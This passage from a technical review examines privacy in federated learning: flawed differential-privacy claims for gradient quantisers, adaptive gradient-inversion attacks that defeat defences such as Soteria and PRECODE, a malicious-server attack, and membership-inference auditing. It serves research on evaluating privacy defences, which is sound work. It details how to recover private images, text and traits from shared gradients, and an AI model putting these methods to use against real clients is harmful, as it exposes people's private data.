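With the repaired rounding, raising g from 0 to 0.2 raises the probability of sending 1 from 0.25 to 0.35, a factor of 1.4. If a record changes 20 entries in this way, the total ε is at most 20 · ln 1.4, or about 6.7, with δ = 0. This guarantee is weak, but the unrepaired rounding exposed the record almost 99% of the time. If the record could move all 20 entries from one end of the range to the other, the total ε would be about 22. The client therefore has to limit a record's effect on the whole gradient, not just on each entry.

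Youn, Ziani and colleagues (2023), in *Randomized Quantization is All You Need for Differential Privacy in Federated Learning*, use a similar idea with more than two levels. Their Randomized Quantization Mechanism processes each gradient entry x as follows:

1. Clip x to the range from −c to c, and place m evenly spaced levels from −(c + Δ) to c + Δ.
2. Keep the lowest and highest levels, and keep each of the others with probability q.
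3. Find the closest remaining levels below and above x, and round to one of them at random, with probabilities that make the result equal x on average.

Removing levels at random lets a value round to any level, whereas with fixed levels it could round only to the two on either side of it, as in ordinary random rounding. The margin Δ is also necessary, because without it the largest possible entry would equal the top level and always round to it.

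In the main experiments there are 16 levels, numbered 0 to 15, with Δ = c and q = 0.42. An entry equal to c lies a quarter of the way from level 11 to level 12, but it can still come out as level 10. For example, if levels 10 and 14 remain and levels 11, 12 and 13 disappear, the client rounds down to 10 with probability 2.75/4. This route has an overall probability of about 2.4%. Adding up all the routes to an output gives its probability, and none of the 16 probabilities is zero.

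Youn and colleagues prove that, for one entry,

ε ≤ ln(2(1 − q)²(1 + c/Δ)) + m · ln(1/(1 − q))

With their settings, the bound is about 9.0. Their formula for the exact probabilities gives a worst case of about 5.5, so one entry can make an output about 240 times as likely. They apply the mechanism to each entry separately, so in the worst case the losses add up to an ε of about 5,500 for 1,000 entries. Secure aggregation would reduce what the server learns. They calculate smaller losses for sums over 40 devices, but only for a single entry, and leave a theory of whole updates to future work.

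On handwritten characters, the mechanism gave better accuracy than an earlier private quantiser at four bits per entry, with a lower privacy loss per entry. This is good evidence that random rounding can replace added noise without needlessly reducing accuracy, but it doesn't show that the trained model had a small ε.

Even a quantiser with a correct proof may not protect the client from the server. *Layered Randomized Quantization for Communication-Efficient and Privacy-Preserving Distributed Learning* (Yan, Li and colleagues, 2023) describes a quantiser whose error is exactly Gaussian when the step size is drawn at random from a suitable distribution. The client adds a random offset to its value before rounding, and the server, which knows the offset, subtracts it afterwards.

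The server needs the offset and the step size to decode the message, and once these are known, the rounding is deterministic. Suppose the step is 1 and the offset is 0.1. A value of 0.3 becomes 0.4, which rounds to 0, and a value of 0.45 becomes 0.55, which rounds to 1. A server that knows the offset can tell these values apart with certainty. The two values round differently for 15% of offsets, so δ is at least 0.15 against the server. The Gaussian guarantee holds for someone who sees only the decoded result, and Yan and colleagues say they aim to protect against eavesdroppers who see the combined update.

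### A guarantee with δ = 0.8

Xie, Ren and colleagues (2026), in *Compressed Distributed Stochastic Nonconvex Optimization with Differential Privacy*, proposed a way to make almost any compression method private. The participants train without a server and send compressed messages to their neighbours in a network. If C is the original compressor, each participant sends

C(x) with probability 1 − q, and 0 with probability q

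The paper states that this gives (0, δ)-differential privacy with δ = 1 − q, and it proves that training still converges. But its experiment uses q = 0.2, so δ is 0.8, which is a weak privacy guarantee even though ε is zero.

The theorem is correct for a single message because the participant sends zero 20% of the time, which reveals nothing, and δ allows for any disclosure the other 80% of the time. The guarantee therefore holds even for a "compressor" that leaves x unchanged, in which case the participant sends its exact values 80% of the time. If a record is equally likely to be in or out of the data, an attacker can then guess which is true with up to 90% accuracy.

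To reduce δ to 0.00001 for one message, the participant would have to stay silent 99.999% of the time, which would make training extremely slow. Xie and colleagues acknowledge that a larger q slows convergence. They prove convergence and privacy together, but their theorem gives useful privacy only when the participants hardly communicate.

The proof for a whole training run is also flawed because it counts a changed record's effect on only one message. In the algorithm, the record's gradient changes the participant's solution, which the participant uses to compute all its later messages. An attacker therefore gets many chances to see the effect. If every message that gets through reveals the effect, three messages with q = 0.2 expose the record with probability 1 − 0.2³, or 99.2%.

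Xie and colleagues also tested the method on breast cancer data. The original gradient-matching attack recovered one participant's data from ordinary distributed training but failed against the method. A guarantee with δ = 0.8 can't explain this failure, since a method could satisfy it and still reveal the participant's data in most messages.

### Fewer bits can carry the same secret

Supporters of obfuscation can point to a theorem of their own. If X is the private data and φ uses nothing but the gradient g and independent random numbers, then

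I(X; φ(g)) ≤ I(X; g)

where I is mutual information, measured in bits. This is the data processing inequality. It means that no transformation of this kind can reveal more about the data than the gradient does. CENSOR doesn't quite meet the condition, because it also uses the private data to choose between its 20 attempts, so its choice could reveal something that the gradient doesn't.

The inequality doesn't determine how much information a transformation removes. If φ is invertible, as tanh and multiplication by ten are, anyone who has φ(g) can recover g, so φ removes no information and the two sides are equal.

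Transformations that can't be inverted lose information about the gradient, but not always about the secret. Suppose a 32-bit gradient entry is positive for patients with a disease and negative for everyone else, and its size is random and unrelated to the disease. Taking the sign removes 31 of the 32 bits but still reveals the diagnosis. In a real network, the link between each entry and the diagnosis would be weaker, but there would be many more entries. The signs of a million entries take up a million bits, and 33 bits are enough to give every person on Earth a different number.

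The rounding examples show how quickly small amounts of information add up across entries. Suppose a record is equally likely to be present or absent, and its presence raises an entry from 0 to 0.2. The exact entry reveals whether the record is present, which is one bit of information. The unrepaired rounding cuts this to 0.11 bits, but if the record raises 20 entries in the same way, the rounded entries together reveal about 0.95 bits, nearly as much as the exact gradient. With the repaired rounding, each entry reveals less than 0.01 bits, and 20 entries together reveal at most 0.17 bits.

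### Where in the sequence the noise comes

A client can combine any of these transformations with noise, and the amount of noise it needs depends on which comes first. If the client clips each record's gradient to length 1, adds up the results and adds Gaussian noise, it can then take signs, round, prune or apply tanh without weakening the guarantee. If it transforms each gradient first, it must scale the noise to the largest change that one transformed gradient can make to the sum.

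The table gives the noise needed for one release with ε = 0.5 and δ = 0.00001, for a model with a million weights, using the same classical formula. In each row, the client sums the results for its records before adding noise.

| What the client does to each record's gradient | Greatest length of the result | Noise per entry |
|---|---|---|
| Clips it to length 1 | 1 | 9.7 |
| Divides it by its norm | 1 | 9.7 |
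| Applies tanh to each entry | 1,000 | 9,700 |
| Takes the sign of each entry | 1,000 | 9,700 |
| Leaves it unchanged | No limit | No amount is enough |

Tanh and sign limit each entry to a size of 1, but a vector with a million entries of that size has a Euclidean norm of 1,000. Clipping and normalisation limit the norm of the whole vector, which is why they work much better with noise. A client that sends signs should therefore clip the gradient, add noise and take the signs last. With the clipped gradient (0.18, 0.37, 0.91) and noise of standard deviation 9.7, the last sign is correct only about 54% of the time. That is almost useless for one record, but the correct direction emerges when the sum covers many records.

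It also matters who applies the transformation. *Gradient Transformer* (Nguyen, Tran and colleagues, 2026) considers organisations that have private text but can't afford to train a large language model on it. Each organisation trains a small model on its own computers and sends the change in the model's weights to a service provider. The provider then uses another neural network, the Gradient Transformer, to convert this change into an update for a large model.

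To build the translator, the provider splits a public text dataset into many parts and trains both the small and the large model on each part. Each part yields a pair of weight changes, one from each model. The Gradient Transformer treats the changes to a model's successive blocks like words in a sentence and learns to translate one sequence into the other. Across six datasets, it recovered an average of about 92% of the performance gap between the small and large models, compared with 59% for the best competing method.

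This transformation is highly nonlinear, and the organisation's text never leaves its computers, but the provider receives the small model's exact weight change before translating it. Even a perfectly private translation couldn't protect the organisation from the provider, which already has the input. If several organisations take part, the provider averages their changes only after receiving each one.

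Nguyen and colleagues' method allows each organisation to protect its records earlier, by training its small model with a method such as DP-SGD. The weight change then has a differential privacy guarantee before the provider receives it. The Gradient Transformer learned from public data and never uses the private text, so the large model's update has the same ε and δ for each organisation's records. Nguyen and colleagues report that performance remains highly competitive under strict differential privacy. If an organisation trains its small model without this protection, the provider cannot add the guarantee later.

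## Does the protection survive an attacker who knows the transformation?

A transformation that fails the definition of differential privacy could still protect people in practice, because telling two datasets apart is much easier than recovering a photograph. Only experiments can show whether attackers can recover photographs from the transformed gradients.

How well a transformation protects gradients depends on whether the attacker knows about it. A static attacker runs an attack designed for unprotected gradients, while an adaptive attacker knows the defence and designs the attack around it. The server's operator usually knows the defence, because the server coordinates the training and often supplies the clients' software. Most adaptive tests date from 2021 to 2024, so their attacks are no longer current, but they show why so many defences looked stronger than they were.

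### The best attack depends on the defence

Balunović, Dimitrov and colleagues (2021), in *Bayesian Framework for Gradient Leakage*, worked out what the best possible attacker would do. They describe a defence by p(g | x), the probability that a client with record x sends the update g. The attacker also has a prior p(x), meaning how plausible each record is before the update arrives. If the attack counts as a success when the guess lands within a distance r of the true record, the best guess is the x₀ that maximises

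∫ p(g | x) · p(x) dx  over all x within distance r of x₀

This integral is too hard to compute for real images, so Balunović and colleagues search for a record with a high value of log p(g | x) + log p(x), averaged over a few nearby points.

The older attacks implicitly assumed that the defence adds Gaussian noise and that all records are equally plausible. The formula shows that matching gradients by squared distance is the right method under those assumptions, because the logarithm of a Gaussian density is a negative squared distance, up to scaling and an additive constant. Against a different defence it may be the wrong method, and then its failure is weak evidence of how much an attacker could learn from the update.

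In one test, the defence set a random half of the gradient entries to zero and then added Gaussian noise. A squared-distance attack treats each zeroed entry as evidence that the true entry was near zero, whereas the Bayesian attack allows for the chance that the defence zeroed it. On single CIFAR-10 images and an untrained network, the Bayesian attack reached 20.7 decibels, compared with 16.6 for squared distance and 18.7 for cosine distance. When the defence added only Gaussian noise, the Bayesian and squared-distance attacks scored almost the same, as the theory predicts.

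Balunović and colleagues then broke three published defences with attacks much simpler than the theory. Soteria alters the gradient of one layer, so they discarded that layer's gradient and matched the rest. This worked even when the protected layer held about 80% of the network's weights. An attacker who doesn't know which layer Soteria protects can try them all.

PRECODE's random step comes just before the output layer, but an attacker can divide a first-layer neuron's weight gradients by its bias gradient. The random draw changes both by the same factor, so the division cancels it. Balunović and colleagues recovered the images perfectly on a fully connected network, using their own implementation of PRECODE.

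The third defence, ATS (automatic transformation search), trains on heavily altered copies of the images, with alterations chosen to make the gradients hard to invert. Balunović and colleagues ran the existing direction-matching attack in the first rounds of training and still recovered large parts of the images. The attack worked less well later in training, and they accept that ATS protects well at that stage. All three attacks targeted one image at a time.

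### Copying the transformation

Many defences fall to an even simpler change. The attacker applies the client's transformation φ to the dummy gradient before comparing it with the update:

minimise over x′:  ‖φ(∇L(x′, y)) − φ(g)‖²

Suppose the client prunes the gradient (0.3, 0.6, 1.5) to its two largest entries and sends (0, 0.6, 1.5). A static attacker who tries the true record compares its full gradient with the one sent and finds a squared distance of 0.09, so the search may move to a wrong record that fits better. If the attacker prunes the dummy gradient too, the distance for the true record is zero.

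In 2025, Luo and colleagues tested five defences on MNIST digits, using this and similar changes to adapt the direction-matching attack to each one. The last two columns give the reconstruction quality in decibels.

| Defence | How the attack adapts | Static | Adaptive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pruning the smallest 90% of entries | Prunes the dummy gradient in the same places | 12.9 | 36.1 |
| Soteria | Same | 10.8 | 38.7 |
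| Dual gradient pruning, which removes the smallest 75% and largest 5% | Same | 9.7 | 35.6 |
| PRECODE | Searches for the random draw along with the image | 3.6 | 57.4 |
| CENSOR | Waits until the client stops using the defence | 8.2 | 16.4 |

At 36 decibels, the mean squared error is about 0.00025, and few people could tell the copy from the original. Against a static attacker, all five defences looked effective.

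Clients could try to keep the defence's settings secret, but an attacker can often estimate them from the update alone, as Li, Zhang and colleagues (2022) did in *Auditing Privacy Defenses in Federated Learning via Generative Gradient Leakage*. The share of zeros reveals the pruning rate, the positions of the zeros in Soteria's layer reveal which entries it removed, and the length of a clipped gradient reveals the clipping bound. They then searched the output of an image generator for a picture whose gradient, after the same transformation, matched the update. They reported high-resolution reconstructions of faces and ImageNet photographs where earlier attacks failed, but warned that their findings "may not be general in scope".

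Randomness doesn't always help the client either. PRECODE draws a small number of random values that affect millions of gradient entries, so the attacker can treat them as extra unknowns and solve for them. This doesn't work against independent noise on every entry, which adds one unknown per entry. Luo and colleagues showed that averaging over many simulated draws, a standard way to attack random defences, doesn't help against added noise.

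### A smooth stand-in for the sign function

Copying the transformation fails when the client sends only the signs of the gradient entries. The attacker needs to find small changes to the dummy image that improve the match, but small changes to a gradient entry almost never change its sign, so the attacker usually can't tell which changes help.

Yue and colleagues got round this in 2022 by using tanh in place of the sign function on the attacker's side:

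minimise over x′:  ‖tanh(g′) − sign(g)‖²

where g′ is the dummy gradient. Like the sign function, tanh tends to 1 for large positive entries and −1 for large negative ones, but it changes smoothly in between. Suppose the client sent +1 and the dummy entry is −0.5. With true signs, the squared gap is 4, and it's still 4 if the entry rises to −0.4. With tanh the gap falls from 2.14 to 1.90, which tells the search that it's moving the right way.

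Gradient signs contain no information about size, so the first reconstructions had low contrast. Yue and colleagues stretched the contrast with ordinary image software, and the main objects and the structure of the background became visible. The signs from a single neuron fit any record with positive inputs, but a network has thousands of neurons, and few natural pictures fit all of their signs.

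The rest of their attack has four steps:

1. Start from random pixels and shrink the image to a quarter of its width and height, which reduces the unknowns from 49,152 to 3,072.
2. Enlarge the small image and run it through the client's model to get a dummy gradient.
3. Adjust the small image to bring the dummy gradient closer to the update, and keep going until the gap is small enough.
4. Enlarge the result and clean it up with a neural network trained on public photographs that the attacker has deliberately degraded.

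They tested it on batches of 16 ImageNet photographs, 128 pixels wide, after five local epochs, and assumed that the attacker already had the labels. The older direction-matching attack recovered nothing useful in this setting, even from unaltered updates, so a defence tested against it here would have passed even if it did nothing.

The new attack recovered recognisable images from updates rounded to three bits and from updates with 95% of their entries set to zero. Neither the shrinking nor the clean-up worked well alone. Yue and colleagues also attacked Soteria and PRECODE without adapting the search to these defences. The search found a damaged image that matched the altered update, and the clean-up network then repaired it. The results were close to the originals, so an attacker with better knowledge of what photographs look like could defeat both defences without adapting to them.

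### Training a network to reverse the defence

Instead of searching for the image behind an update, an attacker can train a neural network to recover it. *Learning To Invert* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2022) demonstrates this attack. The server needs auxiliary images that resemble the client's. It computes the current model's gradient on each one, applies the client's defence to that gradient, and trains the network to recover the image from the result. The server therefore doesn't have to work out how to reverse the defence by hand.

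The server trained a plain three-layer inversion network on 50,000 CIFAR-10 images, which took about an hour and a half on one consumer graphics card. It then attacked images the network hadn't seen. The table gives the mean squared error for one image and LeNet, a small early image classifier with about 15,000 weights. Pruning removed 99% of entries, and Gaussian noise had a standard deviation of 0.1.

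| Attack | No defence | Sign | Pruning | Gaussian noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direction matching | 0.022 | 0.116 | 0.138 | 0.150 |
| Matching with an image generator | 0.001 | 0.091 | 0.043 | 0.124 |
| Learning to Invert | 0.004 | 0.014 | 0.029 | 0.012 |

An attacker who ignored the update and always submitted the average CIFAR-10 image would score roughly 0.06. Five of the six results for the older attacks against the three defences are worse than that. All three results for Learning to Invert are much better, so the altered gradients must still have contained a good deal of information about the image. The older attacks mostly did poorly even though Wu and colleagues had adjusted them slightly for each defence, so an attacker who knows about a defence can still adapt to it badly.

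The attack that uses an image generator did best on unprotected gradients, so anyone who chose an attack from those results would have chosen the wrong one for judging the defences.

Wu and colleagues attacked BERT, a language model with about 86 million trainable weights, while it learned to judge whether sentences were grammatical. From the signs of one sentence's gradient, their trained network recovered 64% of the words in the correct positions, compared with 62% from the full gradient. Taking signs did not reduce what this network recovered, although it reduced recovery by the older attack TAG from 8% to 2%.

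In one case the older attack, TAG, outperformed the newer one. On a small language model, TAG recovered every word from the signs but only 74% from the full gradient, so a client who switched to sharing signs would have made its text easier to recover with TAG. Wu and colleagues checked this suspicious result and concluded that the objective TAG used for signs happened to suit the problem better than the one designed for full gradients.

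### Inferring a trait

Li and colleagues tested whether defences stop property inference, and they set up their experiment as a game that isolates the effect of knowing the defence:

1. The client picks a sensitive trait at random and draws a batch of records that share it.
2. It computes the gradient and applies the defence.
3. The attacker sees the result, along with the model and some auxiliary data, and guesses the trait.

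The static and adaptive attackers both train a classifier on gradients computed from auxiliary records. The only difference is that the adaptive attacker applies the defence to those gradients before training.

The score is called the advantage. If p is the share of correct guesses and p* is the share an attacker would get right by always guessing the commoner trait, then

advantage = max(p − p*, 0) / (1 − p*)

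An advantage of 0 means that the update didn't help, and 1 means that every guess was right.

On US census records with the sex column removed, in batches of 16 and with 1,000 auxiliary records, the attacker's advantage was 0.94 with no defence. When the client pruned 99% of the gradient entries, the static attacker's advantage fell to zero, but the adaptive attacker's was still 0.78. Based on the reported figures, always guessing the more common sex would be right about 68% of the time, so an advantage of 0.78 means about 93% correct guesses, compared with 98% with no defence.

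The static classifier probably failed because it had never seen a gradient made up almost entirely of zeros. Keeping only the signs of the gradient also reduced the static attacker's advantage to zero, but it did not stop the adaptive attacker. A variational bottleneck, the kind of random layer that PRECODE uses, did little against either attacker. Of the five defences, only DP-SGD brought the adaptive attacker's advantage close to zero, and it reduced the model's accuracy.

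The fifth defence used adversarial perturbation, a method borrowed from work on fooling image classifiers. The client trains its own classifier to predict the trait from a gradient, then changes each entry of the real gradient by at most 0.005 to make that classifier wrong. This reduced the static attacker's advantage to zero but raised the adaptive attacker's from 0.94 to 1.00, the maximum.

The nudge leaks the trait because its direction depends on the trait. Suppose one entry averages +0.001 for women and −0.001 for men, with a standard deviation of 0.003. An attacker who guesses "woman" when the entry is positive and "man" when it is negative is right about 63% of the time. The defence pushes women's entries down by 0.005 and men's up by 0.005, so the averages become −0.004 and +0.004, which reverses their order and puts them four times as far apart. A static attacker who keeps the same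 rule is now right only 9% of the time, which counts as zero on the advantage score. An adaptive attacker reverses the rule and is right 91% of the time.

Anyone who judged this defence by the static attacker would have ranked it equal to perfect secrecy.

### The same mistake in image classification

Researchers had already seen attackers adapt to similar defences in work on adversarial examples, which are images altered so slightly that people don't notice but a classifier gets them wrong. Attackers usually find such images by following the classifier's gradient. Many defences published in the 2010s made that gradient useless, for instance by rounding the input or adding a random step, and the known attacks failed. Attackers then replaced the rounding with a smooth approximation or averaged over the randomness, and defeated many of the defences. Yue and colleagues use tanh as the same kind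 of smooth approximation, and the title of their paper echoes one from that earlier research.

Researchers in that field now expect a new defence to face attacks built specifically to break it. Li and colleagues cite this experience as their reason for including an adaptive attacker.

When someone breaks a classifier's defence, its owner can install a better one that stops the attack. A new defence can't protect gradient updates that a client has already sent. The server can store them, so a client that relied on Soteria in 2021 can't do anything about an attack that someone invents in 2026.

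### The defences of 2025 and 2026

The newer defences are harder to judge because fewer people have tried to break them. Luo and colleagues beat CENSOR only by waiting until the client had switched it off, so their test doesn't show that anyone can invert its orthogonal updates. Even with CENSOR off, the images they recovered were much worse than for the other four defences. A client could leave CENSOR on throughout training, but they found that this severely reduced the model's accuracy.

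They designed SVDefense with adaptive attackers in mind. These are their results for CIFAR-10:

| Defence | Decibels | Structural similarity |
|---|---|---|
| None | 23.9 | 0.84 |
| Soteria | 24.1 | 0.85 |
| Pruning | 19.3 | 0.69 |
| CENSOR | 19.3 | 0.69 |
| Gaussian noise | 12.8 | 0.25 |
| SVDefense | 12.5 | 0.14 |

Soteria performed no better than sending the gradient unaltered. Luo and colleagues also report that SVDefense beat existing defences against a more powerful adaptive attacker, though they consider that attacker less practical. This is better evidence than most new defences have, but it comes from SVDefense's designers. Soteria and PRECODE also passed their designers' tests, and other researchers broke them within a year or so.

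The evidence for HyperFL++, NODE and the method that combines scrambled images with random zeroing comes mainly from tests against existing attacks. In Ren and Zhang's test of NODE on chest X-rays, the CI-Net attack's similarity score fell from 0.95 with no defence to 0.06 at NODE's stronger setting. CI-Net scored 0.96 against Soteria in the same test, although Soteria stopped three of the other attacks. A defence's apparent strength can therefore depend almost entirely on which existing attack the testers choose.

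A rough calculation suggests that an attacker might adapt to NODE by comparing each dummy gradient with NODE's update, because NODE hardly changes the ranking of the candidates. At the recommended setting, the cosine between a dummy gradient and the update is about a tenth of the cosine between that dummy gradient and the true gradient, plus a random error. The error is typically around 0.0003 in an 18-layer network with about 11 million weights. The true batch therefore scores about 0.1, and a batch with an unrelated gradient scores close to zero.

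The direction-matching attack balances this cosine against a penalty for speckled images, and a penalty tuned for ordinary gradients could easily outweigh a signal ten times weaker. An adaptive attacker would start by reducing the penalty. This might not be enough, since recognising the right images is easier than finding them, and Ren and Zhang's matching attacks failed. But a reduced penalty is easy to test, and somebody should test it before hospitals rely on NODE for X-rays.

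### When the server alters the model

The most powerful recent results assume an attacker stronger than an honest-but-curious server. *ARES* (Gong, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) assumes a malicious server that can change the weights and biases it sends to clients but not the architecture. The attack's success therefore doesn't show what an honest-but-curious server could do.

ARES changes a fully connected layer so that all its neurons have the same weights but different thresholds. For the records (2, 5) and (4, 1), neurons that add the two inputs produce 7 and 5. A neuron with a threshold of 6 responds only to the first record, and its gradient, with the bias entry first, is (0.3, 0.6, 1.5). A neuron with a threshold of 4 responds to both records, and if the second record's bias gradient is 0.1, its gradient is (0.4, 1.0, 1.6). Subtracting the first gradient from the second leaves (0.1, 0.4,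 0.1). Dividing the last two entries by the first gives (4, 1), so the attacker has separated the batch without any search.

When this layer comes after convolutional ones, division returns only its input h. ARES sets the first convolutional layer to random weights and makes the later ones pass their input straight through. It then uses the fact that image compression works. A photograph x can be written as Ψα, where Ψ is a fixed set of wave patterns and α is a list of numbers, most of them close to zero. The attacker looks for a short list that explains h:

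minimise over α:  ‖α‖₁ + ‖h − μAα − μb‖₂

Here A combines the first layer's weights with the wave patterns, b holds the biases, and μ corrects for the average effect of the ReLUs. The first term favours lists with many zeros.

The reconstructions averaged 105 decibels for ImageNet batches of 32, which is practically exact, and 42 decibels for batches of 256. The best attack that did not modify the model reached 19 decibels for batches of 32 and failed for batches of 256.

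Gong and colleagues then added defences. When clients rounded or pruned their updates, ARES still outperformed the strongest earlier attack of its kind, and the recovered images improved as clients kept more bits or entries. Against ATS, it reached 87 decibels, but it recovered the altered copies that the client had trained on, which revealed only what the alterations had left of the originals. With secure aggregation over ten clients, the attacker sent each client a different model, which let ARES average 52 decibels across 640 images in total.

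Clients could detect this server by inspecting the weights it sends, because a layer with identical rows looks nothing like a layer from normal training. They would have to make this check separately, since rounding or pruning gradients does not detect the altered layer.

### How realistic these attackers are

The argument that production systems leak little also applies to adaptive attacks. An attacker who knows the defence still has to deal with large batches, many local steps and a trained model, and some adaptive attacks need auxiliary data as well.

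The weakest objection to these attacks is that they need auxiliary data. Learning to Invert did nearly as well with 5,000 images as with 50,000, and with only 500 it still beat the older attacks against all three defences. Wu and colleagues then trained the client's model on five of the ten CIFAR-10 classes and gave the attacker images mostly from the other five. With only 250 images from the client's classes, the attack's error under sign compression stayed at or below 0.02.

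Without auxiliary images from the right classes, the attack did badly at first. It recovered when Wu and colleagues added artificial images with the same mix of coarse and fine detail as the images from the wrong classes. The error was then 0.036 for signs and 0.029 for noise, still far lower than with the older attacks. For text, the attacker needed only to know how common each word is. Whoever runs the server for a phone keyboard or a hospital network will generally know much more than that about the clients' data. The attacks on Soteria, pruning and PRECODE need no auxiliary data.

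Batch size is a much stronger objection for honest-but-curious servers. Balunović and colleagues attacked single images, and Wu and colleagues attacked at most four images or one text at a time. Wu and colleagues expected larger batches to be harder for their network, but it still worked with four images on LeNet, where its error under the three defences was between 0.023 and 0.031. Yue and colleagues' attack worked on 16 images with five local epochs. These results don't show that an honest-but-curious server could recover photographs from a pruned update averaged over hundreds of images. However, larger batches don't protect against Li and colleagues' attack when the records share the trait.

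Balunović and colleagues found that networks leaked less as training went on, and Li and colleagues saw the same for attacks that used a single round. Gradients shrink as the model improves, which leaves the attacker less variation to work with. An attacker who combines evidence from several rounds can make up for much of this, and on most of Li and colleagues' datasets did better than an attacker who saw any single round. Because early updates leak the most, Balunović and colleagues recommend testing defences throughout training, not only at the end.

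Strong enough distortion can also stop a current attack. *Breaking the Privacy Promise* (2026) describes an attack on vision transformers fine-tuned with LoRA. It still worked against mild noise and clipping, but strong noise greatly weakened it. A client can hide its data by distorting the gradient enough, but the adaptive tests show that this takes more distortion than static attacks suggest, and that an attacker's failure to recover an image is not a reliable measure of how much is needed.

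## Should privacy be judged by the average record or the most exposed one?

Researchers usually report an average when they test a gradient transformation. Zhang and colleagues, for example, averaged the quality of ten reconstructed photographs to score CENSOR. Studies of membership inference usually report the share of all members that an attack identifies. Differential privacy instead protects every record. A defence that hides most records can have a good average and still expose a few people.

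### A defence that always exposes one person

Aerni and colleagues illustrate the problem with a mechanism they call "name and shame". It outputs 1 if one particular person's record is in the training data and 0 if it isn't, and it reveals nothing about anyone else. Suppose someone tests it in the usual way, on a dataset D in which a random half of the records are members. An attacker can identify the named person but can only guess about everyone else, so over the whole dataset

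true positive rate ≤ false positive rate + 1/|D|

where |D| is the number of records. With 50,000 records and a false positive rate of 0.1%, the true positive rate is at most 0.102%. With a million records, it's at most 0.1001%. The measured leakage shrinks as the dataset grows, but the mechanism still exposes the named person every time.

Measuring an attack's true positive rate at a low false positive rate can still miss a single exposed record. In the earlier example, this measure revealed an attack that identified 100 of 10,000 members with certainty. If the attack had identified only one, the true positive rate would have been about 0.11%, compared with 0.1% for random guessing, and few people would have noticed. Name and shame does not satisfy differential privacy, because the bound on membership inference applies to each person separately, including the person named.

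### Which records a real model exposes

Aerni and colleagues found a milder version of this in ordinary image classifiers. They analysed 20,000 undefended models, each trained on a random half of CIFAR-10's 50,000 training images. They used LiRA (the likelihood ratio attack), in which the attacker trains "shadow models" with and without the target record. The attacker notes how confidently each shadow model predicts the record's label, fits one bell curve to the models that saw the record and another to those that didn't, and checks which curve better fits the victim model's confidence.

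Suppose the confidence score for an ordinary photograph of a cat averages 5.0 when the model trains without it and 5.3 when the model trains with it, with a standard deviation of 1. At a false positive rate of 0.1%, the attack detects the photograph 0.26% of the time. The score for a photograph of people with the label "truck" might average −3 without it in training and 3 with it, because a model can learn that label only by memorising it. At the same standard deviation and false positive rate, the attack detects this photograph 99.8% of the time.

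LiRA had a true positive rate of 4% over all the images, but 99.9% for the single most exposed image. The most exposed images had wrong labels or showed something odd, such as a boat on land or an aeroplane without wings.

Medical data show the same pattern. *Disparate privacy risks from medical AI*, published in *Nature* in June 2026, reports near-perfect attacks on individual patients even where the overall success rate was close to random guessing. Patients from underrepresented groups were more exposed, whether the researchers grouped them by disease, race, insurance or sex. The researchers want developers to assess the risk to individual patients before releasing a model (Technical University of Munich [TUM], 2026).

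### Five defences tested on planted records

Measuring one record's exposure at a false positive rate of 0.1% takes thousands of training runs. Aerni and colleagues avoided this by planting 500 records, called canaries, that imitate the most exposed ones. For each defence, they trained 64 models, using each canary in a random half of them and the other 49,500 images in all of them. Guessing whether each model was trained on each canary gives 32,000 guesses per defence. About 16,000 of these are about non-members, so a false positive rate of 0.1% means about 16 false alarms.

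The result of an audit depends heavily on the choice of canaries. In the undefended models, the 500 most exposed real images gave a true positive rate of only 63%, because exposure falls off quickly after the first few. Random images with wrong labels came close to the worst-case rate of 99.9%. Canaries also have to differ from each other. If an auditor plants hundreds of images of boats on land, the model learns that boats can be on land and can fit these images without memorising any of them.

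Aerni and colleagues used this method on five heuristic defences, which have no proof of privacy, and adapted their attacks where they could. They tested two versions of self-supervised learning, SimCLR and MoCo. They also tuned DP-SGD for high accuracy, which left so little noise that its formal guarantee was practically meaningless. The last two columns give true positive rates at a false positive rate of 0.1%.

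| Defence | What it does | Accuracy | Standard attack, average record | Adapted attack, planted records |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HAMP | Trains for lower confidence and randomises the confidence scores it outputs | 88.0% | 2.1% | 28.5% |
| RelaxLoss | Keeps the training loss from falling too low | 88.6% | 2.2% | 74.1% |
| SELENA | Copies predictions from models that never saw the record | 92.9% | 6.8% | 52.7% |
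| Self-supervised, SimCLR | Learns image features without labels | 88.1% | 5.8% | 40.6% |
| Self-supervised, MoCo | Same | 88.4% | 2.0% | 65.0% |
| DFKD | Trains the final model only on synthetic images | 91.8% | 1.3% | 72.2% |
| DP-SGD, medium accuracy | Clips gradients and adds noise | 88.3% | 0.7% | 2.7% |
| DP-SGD, high accuracy | Same, with less noise | 91.1% | 2.2% | 9.5% |
| No defence | | 94.1% | 13.4% | 100% |

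DFKD had the best average privacy of the heuristic defences, but only RelaxLoss exposed the planted records more than DFKD did. Aerni and colleagues used the standard attack for both measurements of RelaxLoss, SELENA and DFKD, so the whole increase in measured exposure came from looking at different records.

Canaries have to suit the defence, and SELENA is an example. Its final model can memorise a mislabelled image, even though it learns each record's label from models that didn't train on that record. If the mislabelled image has a near-duplicate in the data, some of the models that label the duplicate will have trained on the mislabelled image, and they pass on its wrong label. The true positive rate was 13.8% for mislabelled images alone, 52.7% when they had duplicates that were present half the time, and 99.7% when the duplicates were always present.

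For HAMP, the adapted attack did not use the randomised confidence scores. It submitted 18 shifted or flipped copies of each image and recorded which ones the model classified correctly. Wrong labels make no difference to a self-supervised model, so the canaries for defences that use self-supervised training were images from a different collection, ImageNet.

DP-SGD leaked about a tenth as much as HAMP at similar accuracy. This advantage disappeared when Aerni and colleagues pushed DP-SGD's accuracy to about 92%, where it leaked 63.2%, more than SELENA did at a higher accuracy. The study used only one dataset, and the attack on DP-SGD used only the finished model. A federated server sees every update, so it could probably learn more.

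None of the five heuristic defences transforms shared gradients, so these figures don't show how much Soteria or NODE leaks. But judging privacy by the most exposed record probably matters at least as much for gradients. Suppose a batch contains 15 records that the model already fits well, with gradients of length 0.1, and one mislabelled record with a gradient of length 5. In the average, the mislabelled record contributes a vector of length 0.31, and the other 15 together contribute at most 0.09. Top-k pruning could make this worse, since the largest entries will mostly come from the mislabelled record. If an attacker then reconstructs that record with a similarity of 0.95 and the others with 0.05, the average similarity is 0.11, which makes the defence look successful.

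### Is average risk enough for an operator?

Jebreel, Sánchez and Domingo-Ferrer (2026) argue in *A Critical Review on the Effectiveness and Privacy Threats of Membership Inference* that tests like these exaggerate the danger and push developers into defences that needlessly reduce accuracy. They count an attack as a real threat only if the data allow a sensitive disclosure, the model is accurate and not badly overfitted, and the attack is reliable and doesn't take too many resources.

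Their test of reliability is precision, the share of flagged records that really are members. If a fraction p of the candidates are members,

precision = p · TPR / (p · TPR + (1 − p) · FPR)

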